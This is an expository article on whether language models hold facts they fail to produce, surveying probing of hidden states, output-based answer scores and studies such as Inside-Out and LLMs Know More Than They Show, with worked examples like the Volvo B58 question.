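# Facts a language model holds but does not produce when asked

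## What it means to say a language model contains a fact

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Researchers call these closed-book questions. The answers have to come from the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusted. Models get many of these questions wrong, and it is often unclear what a wrong answer shows about what the model has learned.

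In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the dataset lists Volvo Buses as the correct answer. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma was by far most likely to answer "BMW".

Gemma's parameters may contain nothing that links the B58 bus to its maker, in which case "BMW" is the best guess it can make from the string "B58". Or the link may be there, but the process of writing an answer fails to bring it out. Because the answer is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires another kind of test. If the fact is missing, the model needs more training or a document to consult, but if it is already present, a better way of asking or of choosing among possible answers might be enough. The available tests are based on how a model turns a question into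 words.

### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token of the question, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looks most closely at Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Information runs only forward through the text, so within each layer, only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole question. The model multiplies the final layer's hidden state at that token by a matrix to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next position.

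A language model computes its output probabilities by projecting one final hidden state. What the earlier layers computed about the question may not give the right word a high probability, which is why a model's answer can differ from what its internal states encode.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. At a temperature of 1, the model's own probabilities apply, and lower temperatures make the likely tokens even more likely. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding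 picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36.

What counts as knowledge also depends on the procedure researchers choose. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a model with latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 samples, drawn at temperature 1, contains the correct identifier. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) drew eight samples at temperature 0.7 and called a fact known if at least three quarters of them were correct, weak if at least a quarter were, and otherwise unknown. A fact that a model gets right once in 50 attempts would pass the first rule but almost certainly be classed as unknown under the second.

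### Asking, offering choices, scoring and probing

The obvious test of whether a model contains a fact is to ask it directly, which is also the test closest to ordinary use. However, the result can change with the wording of the question and the decoding procedure, and the grader has to accept every correct form of the answer. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, the number of English facts counted as known rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 once the grader accepted alternative names.

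One can instead test recognition by showing the model several answers and letting it choose. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model may also reach the right option by rating the others lower. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in a standard set of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model was biased against choosing the new option. They pointed out that the usual format only requires the model to compare concrete options, which is less demanding than judging each one true or false.

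In answer scoring, the researcher supplies candidate answers and computes a number for each, so the model does not have to write or choose anything. The candidates can include an answer that the model would hardly ever write by itself, which makes scoring useful for the Volvo problem. Probing takes its numbers from the model's hidden states.

These tests disagree even on simple facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If all the formats drew on one store, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had already mastered.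 In 47.9 percent of 1,031 cases, the fact was not retrievable by the expected checkpoint.

Saying that a model "contains" a fact means little without specifying how this was tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), for instance, counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in some context resembling the original text, and as known only if the model correctly answers differently phrased questions about it.

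### Three scores from the output

Let *q* be a question and *a* a candidate answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. The probability that the model writes exactly this answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, has 0.1, the answer as a whole has 0.05. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce it about once in twenty attempts. Every factor is at most one, so a long answer tends to score below a short one whether or not it is right. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

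P_norm(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/n) = exp[ (1/n) × Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ]

For the two-token answer this gives the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22.

Both scores measure how likely a string of words is, which depends on more than whether it is true. The same correct answer can take many forms ("Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president"), which divide the probability among them. False answers can also score high because they are fluent. Across 784 questions, Kazei found that the geometric mean of the token probabilities Qwen3-1.7B gave its own answers was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

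The third score, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues. Their prompt states a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, then a proposed answer, George Washington, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to the verdict "True":

P(True) = P("True" | q, a)

In practice, researchers measure the probability the model gives to the letter that stands for the verdict. Gekhman and colleagues labelled the two options "correct" and "incorrect" and computed the probability over the letters A and B alone, so the two probabilities always add up to one. One weakness of P(True) is that its values can lie close to 50 percent. This was typical when Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers without worked examples in the prompt. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers alongside the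 one to be judged improved the results on short-answer tasks.

Here are the three scores that Gekhman and colleagues report for six candidate answers to the Volvo question:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Length-normalised | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 |
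| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 |

Normalising for length lifts the wrong answer "BMW Group" just above the correct "Volvo". P(True) changes the scores much more. It raises "Volvo Buses" from almost zero to a tie for first with "BMW Group", with "BMW" not far behind. These scores differ even though they all come from one model's output on one question, so a low value on one of them is weak evidence that the output contains no information about a fact. Gekhman and colleagues reserve the term hidden knowledge for what a score from the model's internals detects better than any score from its output probabilities.

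### Probes, and what to compare them with

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input and predicts some property, here whether an answer is correct. Most of the probes in this field are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, add the results and a constant *b*, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w · h + b)

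To train a linear probe, a researcher feeds the language model many questions paired with correct or incorrect answers and records the hidden state at the last token of each pair. An optimiser then adjusts the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* until its output *p* is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. This training does not change the language model. Researchers keep the formula linear because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction in the model's states.

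A probe has to be tested on facts that were not in its training data, since otherwise it could have stored the answers in its own weights. Gekhman and colleagues removed from the training set every question that appeared in the test set. For questions about marriage, they also checked that if a training question asked for a person's spouse, that person was not an answer in the test. On the Volvo question, their probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, both higher than all four wrong candidates. This example was picked as an illustration and proves little, so judging a probe requires a measure over many questions. When data are scarce, researchers often use five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

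Probes are usually scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order counts, so a probe whose scores are all far too low can still have a perfect AUC. An AUC computed over a whole dataset also mixes comparisons within one question with comparisons across different questions. A probe can do well on comparisons across questions by recognising which questions are easy for the model, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a hard question.

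A probe can also score highly by learning the task itself rather than by reading information the model encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label, which a probe could solve only by memorising the labels. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random one. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, at 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the random one, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

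Aijaz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question before it had written anything. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95 in three models. It fell to about 0.5 with shuffled labels, or with states from the input layer, where the network has not yet processed the question. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and topic popularity at most 0.60. These controls make it hard to attribute the result to surface features. However, the probe detects whether the model can answer, and reliably predicting that it cannot does not show that the model still contains the answer.

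Kazei applied a stricter standard by comparing each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, its length, the year it mentions and, in one case, how hard the annotator expected it to be. Adding Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by about three percentage points or less, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets. Without the comparison, both probes would have looked like evidence of self-knowledge.

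Even a probe that passes such controls may detect something that only correlates with truth in the training data. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an essay by two philosophers, describes probes that did well on plain statements about companies or scientific facts. Five of the six probes tested on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", scored below chance. A probe that detected "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed" would have scored just as well on the original data.

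### Where the question came from

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested language models for stored facts by giving them sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of the facts they took from Wikidata, and in its top ten for around 60 percent. The researchers had written only one template per relation by hand, and other wordings sometimes worked better, so they called their scores a lower bound on what the models know. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied how well models judge their own answers. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, answers that the model rated more than 50 percent likely to be true were correct far more often than answers in general. This difference grew with model size,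 which suggested to them that models get better at checking answers faster than at producing them.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what models know, "distinct from what they say", without telling the probe which answers were true. They wrote each yes-no question out twice, once with each answer, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for the two versions to minimise [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}². The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from settling on one half for both. The probe was on average somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers, and in one model, UnifiedQA, it stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the answers worse. However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that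 the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left between the two versions once the wording has been evened out, which it may not be. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* tested the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, and found that the probes minimised the formula well but judged truth with an accuracy of only 50 to 57 percent.

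## Probes that pick the right answer when the model gives a wrong one

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's hidden states can point to the right answer when its output does not. It uses answers that the models produced themselves, whereas Burns and colleagues used answers they had written out for the model. The study, which first appeared in October 2024, covers Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruct version, which its developers trained further to follow instructions. The ten datasets include trivia (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), and sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one follows from the other (MNLI).

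A probe reads the hidden state at a particular token, and in a free-text answer the choice of token matters. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The capital is Canberra, a planned city in the south-east". Only "Canberra" determines whether the answer is right. By the end of the sentence, the model is mostly predicting what comes next, and the hidden state may contain little information about the city's name. Earlier probes often read the last token, but Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signs of correctness at the tokens of the exact answer, and probes that read those tokens detected errors clearly better.

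### Choosing among thirty answers

A single greedy answer doesn't show how strongly the model favors it. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. On some questions, the model was right nearly every time. On others, it gave the same wrong answer all 30 times, or gave it most of the time with a few correct answers. Sometimes it split its answers between two options or gave many different ones, with or without the right one among them.

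The probe then scored all 30 answers to each question, and the highest-scoring one became the final answer. If the hidden states favoured the same answers as the output, this method would be about as accurate as ordinary decoding. It was slightly more accurate over TriviaQA as a whole, mainly because of gains on questions where the samples did not favour the correct answer. The clearest case in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* is the group of questions to which Mistral-7B-instruct nearly always gave the same wrong answer. On these, greedy decoding was right 11 percent of the time, a random pick from the samples 15 percent, and the probe's pick 53 percent. Taking the most common sample would fail on every question in this group, because the group consists of questions where the most common sample is wrong.

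On their project page, Orgad and colleagues wrote, with suitable caution, that this "hints that the LLM knows the right answer" and that something causes it to generate the wrong one.

A random pick is too low a baseline for the 53 percent. It is right 15 percent of the time because, on average, four or five of the 30 samples are correct. But a random pick favours whatever answer the model repeats most, and a probe need not. Suppose 26 samples say "Sydney" and four say "Canberra". A random pick gives "Canberra" 13 percent of the time. A score that contains no information about truth, but gives every copy of an answer about the same value, would in effect choose between two answers and be right half the time. With four different answers among the samples, it would be right a quarter of the time. The 53 percent should therefore be compared with a figure somewhere between these, which depends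 on how many different answers a typical question received. Ignoring frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. A score that did nothing else would often pick the rare wrong answer on questions the model usually gets right, which would lower overall accuracy, but overall accuracy rose slightly.

The comparison also leaves out any method that chooses among the samples by the model's own output probabilities, so it can't show that the useful information was missing from the output. A later section covers how much of that information visible features of the answer already provide. On questions where none of the 30 samples was correct, the probe had no correct answer to choose and could only score zero, so the test is uninformative for those questions.

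### Doubting an answer and holding the right one

A probe can show that a model's answer is doubtful without showing that the model holds the right one. It only needs to detect some sign in the hidden states that the answer is unreliable. For example, a probe could correctly flag "Sydney" as a doubtful answer for the capital of Australia even if the model contained nothing about Canberra.

It helps to split a probe's score for an answer *a* to a question *q* into two parts:

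s(q, a) = d(q) + c(q, a)

Here d(q) reflects how easy the question is for the model, and c(q, a) reflects the particular answer. An AUC pooled over many questions also depends on d(q), sometimes heavily. For example, a probe might give a score of 0.9 to all ten answers to an easy question, nine of them correct, and 0.2 to all ten answers to a hard question, one of them correct. This probe cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. But of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUC is 0.90 when ties count as half.

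When the probe has to choose between two answers to one question, d(q) is the same for both and can't affect the choice, so a better-than-chance result has to come from c(q, a). The experiment with 30 samples is therefore evidence about whether the model holds the answer, while a high AUC for error detection alone is not. A correct choice between two candidates can still come from elimination. If the hidden states mark "Sydney" as wrong, the probe can pick "Canberra" even if nothing marks it as right. Elimination can explain less as the number of plausible wrong answers the probe has to rank below the right one increases.

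*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the model's reasoning, before it had committed to an answer, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the same question. So c(q, a) can be real even where d(q) accounts for most of what an ordinary test measures. However, the answers in that study came at the end of worked solutions, and a sign that a solution has gone wrong is quite different from a stored fact.

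In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took candidate answers from multiple-choice tests, so a correct answer was always available. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one, which cancels out the question's difficulty. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the highest-scoring option for Gemma-2-2B was correct 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the option the model rated most probable. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the figures were 61.1 and 41.0 percent.

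They also tried subtracting the hidden state for a question with no answer. The resulting direction was much more consistent across questions, but with Gemma it picked the right option only 27.6 percent of the time, close to chance with four options. It apparently reflected the presence of an answer, right or wrong. A direction's consistency across questions is therefore not evidence that it is related to correctness.

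These results call for some caution because they compare the probe with the probability of a string of words, which is a weak baseline for the reasons given in the first section. An October 2026 listing also gives the paper another title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its conclusion may since have reversed.

### Probes that fail on another task

If a probe detected a general internal signal of truth, it should work on tasks it was not trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Many of the AUC values were above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but on most datasets the probes did little or no better than a detector that used only the model's output scores. Much of the apparent generalization therefore came from information that is also available in the model's output. They concluded that models encode truthfulness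 in several ways rather than through one universal code.

The probes transferred better between tasks that call on similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, based on comparing the directions they found for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, any two of these directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between -0.15 and 0.15. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions partly lined up. A direction from the science questions helped on related school subjects but failed on TruthfulQA.

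Poor transfer doesn't undermine the 53 percent result on TriviaQA, because that probe was trained on trivia and used to choose among trivia answers. But it does limit what one can say about the mechanism. The model may keep separate signals for separate kinds of correctness, or the probe may have learned features that accompany correct answers only in its training data, like the probes that failed on negated statements. Poor transfer alone can't distinguish these explanations, and it would make sense to say that the model knows the answer only if the first is right.

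### Signals that another model also has

Some questions are hard for every model. A probe can predict errors by detecting these questions, without using anything particular to the model that makes the errors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training one probe to predict from Gemma-2-9B's own hidden states whether Gemma would answer correctly, and others to predict the same thing from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B as those models processed the same question. They repeated this with each of the three models as the target, and also trained probes on the representations of an embedding model, which converts text to numbers but doesn't generate text. All the probes took their input from the last token of the question, before any answer was generated.

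On the full test sets, for two of the three models, another model's hidden states predicted factual errors about as well as the model's own. Gemma's own states predicted its errors slightly better, by about 0.02 in AUC, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors. Gemma's advantage may therefore reflect richer hidden states in general.

However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions. On those questions, whatever predicts Llama's success also predicts Gemma's, so a signal found only in Gemma would be hard to detect. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also evaluated the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe reading the other model's states could learn to predict the opposite of that model's success.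 Probes reading a model's own states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but none in mathematics.

The advantage is small, and the predictions are poor. In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the AUC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, was 0.034 higher with Gemma's own states than with the best outside source. This closed 6.8 percent of the gap to a perfect AUC, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the outside source and 0.53 for Gemma's own states. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.081. Qwen-3-32B's own states also had an advantage on two of the three factual datasets, but no clear advantage on the third.

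The advantage is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliable between layers 10 and 15, and tends to grow after that. This pattern would fit a process in which each model retrieves what it has stored about the subject. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power on factual questions remained, so a good part of the signal may come from familiarity with the things mentioned.

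The experiment supports the claim that hidden states predict errors, and indicates that a small part of the signal is specific to the individual model. The "privileged knowledge" that Ashuach and colleagues describe is about whether the model's answer will be correct. Their probes, like those of Aijaz and colleagues, are never given a candidate answer, so the result does not show that the model holds the correct one.

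Kazei's comparison with features of the question supports the same conclusion for Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states added little to predictions of correctness. He also tested several explanations for the much larger gain in Llama 3.2 3B. Size did not explain it, because the larger Qwen3-4B improved on its smaller relative by less than two points. The gain also did not come mainly from the probe recognising upcoming refusals, since about 83 percent of it remained when refusals were excluded. About 81 percent remained when he moved the probe between three sets of factual questions. Training may be the cause. One stage of Meta's training taught Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If so, the signal of doubt that the probe reads is partly a product of how developers trained the model.

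Probes distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers more easily than they predicted whether an answer would be right. On the first task, hidden states added 7.4 points over question features for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei then changed the hidden state before the first word of the answer. Pushing it in one direction made most of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers open like refusals, though only about a third became full refusals. Pushing it in the opposite direction removed refusals, but mostly wrong answers replaced them. More of the replacements should have been correct if the model had known the answers, but all 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so it probably knew few of them. Repeating the experiment on refused questions about older facts would be more informative.

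Even a very high score can come from the subject matter alone. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the right verdict depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. Knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUC of 0.98 for a Qwen model. Adding hidden states to the full set of output-based signals raised the AUC by only 0.002 on that task, and by 0.029 on a multiple-choice task.

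### Wrong answers that look like recall

A model that lacks a fact may work differently internally from one that retrieves something but answers wrongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama, whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. That association leads the model to a correct answer when it is asked for a city where he studied, but a wrong one when it is asked for his birthplace, Honolulu. For an obscure person, such as their example Brenda Johnston, a model may have no association to draw on and answer "Portland" just because it is a plausible city.

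To sort errors into these kinds, Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, each missing one fact about a subject. They then blocked the network's attention to the subject's name, so that later steps of the computation could not use it, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

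They then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

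Every signal, including the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, works well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, answer probability and page views are no better than guessing, and the probes are only moderately better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly whether what it recalls is true.

Part of this contrast follows inevitably from the sorting method. Unassociated errors are defined as those that depend less on the subject than a typical correct answer does, so a probe that detects this dependence will find them easily. Cheang and colleagues respond that disturbing other parts of the computation, such as the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, also affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way. This makes it less likely that the similarity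 comes only from the labels. The two groups do differ internally, since the hidden states give an AUC of 0.69 and the answer's probability gives 0.49, which means that the hidden states carry some information about associated errors that the probability lacks.

Associated errors, which probes detect poorly, made up only 16 percent of all errors in this dataset, but the share was higher for popular subjects. Among the most popular subjects, 14 percent of answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated, so close to three in ten errors were associated. Among the least popular, the figures were 1 and 94 percent. A probe tested mainly on obscure subjects will therefore look better than it would on subjects people ask about more often.

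Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After LLaMA was trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 percent of questions that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of the questions that had led to new associated errors.

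These experiments support a limited version of the claim about doubt, that probes can detect when a model has little relevant information. They don't show whether the model has stored the right answer. If a model says Obama was born in Chicago, the sorting method can't determine whether it has also stored Honolulu.

They also seem at odds with the 53 percent that Orgad and colleagues found for wrong answers the model gave repeatedly, many of which are presumably associated errors. But the two tests differ. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe reads the state just before the answer and compares different questions, while Orgad and colleagues' probe reads each answer as the model writes it and compares it with other answers to the same question. A model's state before "Chicago" may look the same whether the question is about where someone studied or was born, and still change once "Honolulu"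 is in the text.

### More realistic false statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published an influential probe, a small neural network that reads a model's hidden state at the last token of a statement and judges the statement true or false. They built most of their false statements by swapping in a random item, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Some were absurd statements that a model would hardly ever write, such as one saying that zebras get around by flying. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and then made the test harder.

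The repetition succeeded. The best probes on Llama 2-7b were 83 percent accurate on topics left out of their training, which were rotated so that each topic was tested. When asked whether each statement was true, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time. For statements like these, at least, this older model's hidden states contained far more information about what was true than its answers did.

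Servedio and colleagues next used the tested model to help choose the false statements. For each true statement, they filled the same template with every alternative in the data, such as every other city's country, and computed how surprising each version was to the model. They dropped facts whose true version was not among the least surprising tenth, assuming the model did not know them. From the rest, they drew false statements that were at most ten percent more surprising than the true one, and often less surprising. At the same layer of Llama 2-7b, the original probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 74 percent over the five topics that could be compared. New probes trained on the harder statements reached 77 percent. The original probes' accuracy dropped only slightly for cities but fell from 79 to 58 percent for animals. The probes could therefore still partly separate true statements from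 false ones, and since the two were now about equally likely, likelihood alone poorly explains the remaining accuracy.

Their last test used answers the models had written. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only questions with about as many correct answers as incorrect ones. The probes' average accuracy was between 55 and 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This held for both Llama 2-7b and the older OPT-6.7b, whichever layer the probes read. Questions from two other datasets gave similar results.

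Because each selected question has right and wrong answers in about equal numbers, information about which questions are hard, the d(q) term in the formula above, doesn't help the probe. The probe can use only the part of the signal that depends on the answer, which was weak here. Missing knowledge is not an obvious explanation, since the model could answer these questions correctly about half the time. This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that a model's hidden states single out the right answer.

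The result from Servedio and colleagues does not refute the 53 percent on TriviaQA. They used different models and read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal than at the exact answer. Their probe also had to judge each answer separately against a fixed threshold. A probe whose scores shift from question to question could fail this test and still rank the right answer first for each question. Neither study measured how often a probe ranks every correct candidate for a question above every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues set out to do.

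## The study that measured a 40 percent gap

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured how much more a model's hidden states reveal about facts than its output does. Earlier studies had usually judged the output by a single written answer and the hidden states by a classifier, which made the two hard to compare. *Inside-Out* instead defines knowledge as the ability to rank the correct answers to a question above plausible incorrect ones. This definition works with any method that scores each answer, whether the score comes from the output probabilities or from a probe on the hidden states.

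### Counting pairs of answers

Each question has a set of correct answers, which may be different wordings of one name ("NYC" and "New York City"), and a set of plausible incorrect answers, which name other things of the same kind. To compute K for a question *q* and a score *S*, one pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K(q; S) = (pairs in which *S* is higher for the correct answer) / (all pairs)

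K for a fact is the average over all phrasings of the question. K* is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, so it identifies the facts on which a score makes no mistakes.

For a single question, K is an AUC. K only compares answers to the same question, so the d(q) term from the previous section cannot affect it, and a probe cannot raise its K by detecting which questions are easy.

The Volvo question has two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The table shows which of them each score ranks the right way round for Gemma 2 9B:

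| Correct | Incorrect | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo | BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses | Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
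| Volvo Buses | BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

A tie counts as a failure because the definition requires the correct answer to score strictly higher. Of the three output scores, P(True) has the highest K, at 0.625. The probe has a K of 1, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for all three output scores.

The probe's highest value for this question is 0.465, so anyone using it to judge each answer separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have rejected all six.

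The example also shows how much the scores can depend on the labels. "Volvo" counts as correct although the gold answer is "Volvo Buses", and a model could get "Volvo" by copying it from the question. If "Volvo" counted as incorrect, the probe would still rank all the pairs correctly, of which there would be five. The score for P(True) would rise from 0.625 to 0.8, and the score for the answer probability would drop from 0.375 to zero.

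Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge for a whole set of facts. A model has hidden knowledge of the set if, for some internal score,

average K of the internal score > highest average K of any output score + Δ

The internal score can use any of the model's intermediate computations, while the output scores can use only its token probabilities. The margin Δ excludes negligible differences. The definition requires only one internal score, but that score has to beat every possible output score, which is much harder to establish.

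The definition of "hidden" knowledge only concerns which score ranks answers better. It does not mean that the model withholds anything, although the full title of *LLMs*, a United Nations University post about the study, includes the phrase "They Know More Than They Let On". The definition also ignores related facts. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France presumably also knows that Paris is in France, but Gekhman and colleagues left tests of such related knowledge to future work.

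### The questions and the candidate answers

The main experiments test Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in their instruct versions, because those are the versions people use. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that uses fixed templates to turn Wikidata facts into questions. Gekhman and colleagues used four of its 24 relations: whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a work.

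They wanted facts that are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Capitals are too easy to guess, since there are only about 200 and a model can do fairly well by naming a prominent city. Birthplaces don't have one clear answer, because a city, a state and a country could all be right. They also removed questions that had several gold answers or contained the gold answer. The Volvo question stayed in because its gold answer is "Volvo Buses" and the question contains only "Volvo".

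For each of 500 questions per relation, each model generated one answer by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by sampling at temperature 1. The gold answer was missing from these for 64 percent of questions on average, and the researchers added it in those cases. They then dropped questions with labelling problems and set some aside for development, which left between 1,683 and 1,770 test questions per model.

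Sampling from the model itself produces wrong answers that are hard for that model to reject. A list of random companies would rarely have included BMW as a wrong answer to who made a Volvo, and almost any score would have ranked the right answer above most of the list. Each distinct answer counts once, however often the model gave it. The marriage questions alone produced about 315,000 answers to label, more than 200 per question.

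The researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, to label the answers. It is larger than the tested models and comes from a different family. Its prompt for marriage questions is a small decision tree. Qwen checks whether the gold answer is a person, then whether the proposed answer is a person, then whether they are the same person, and finally reviews its own verdict.

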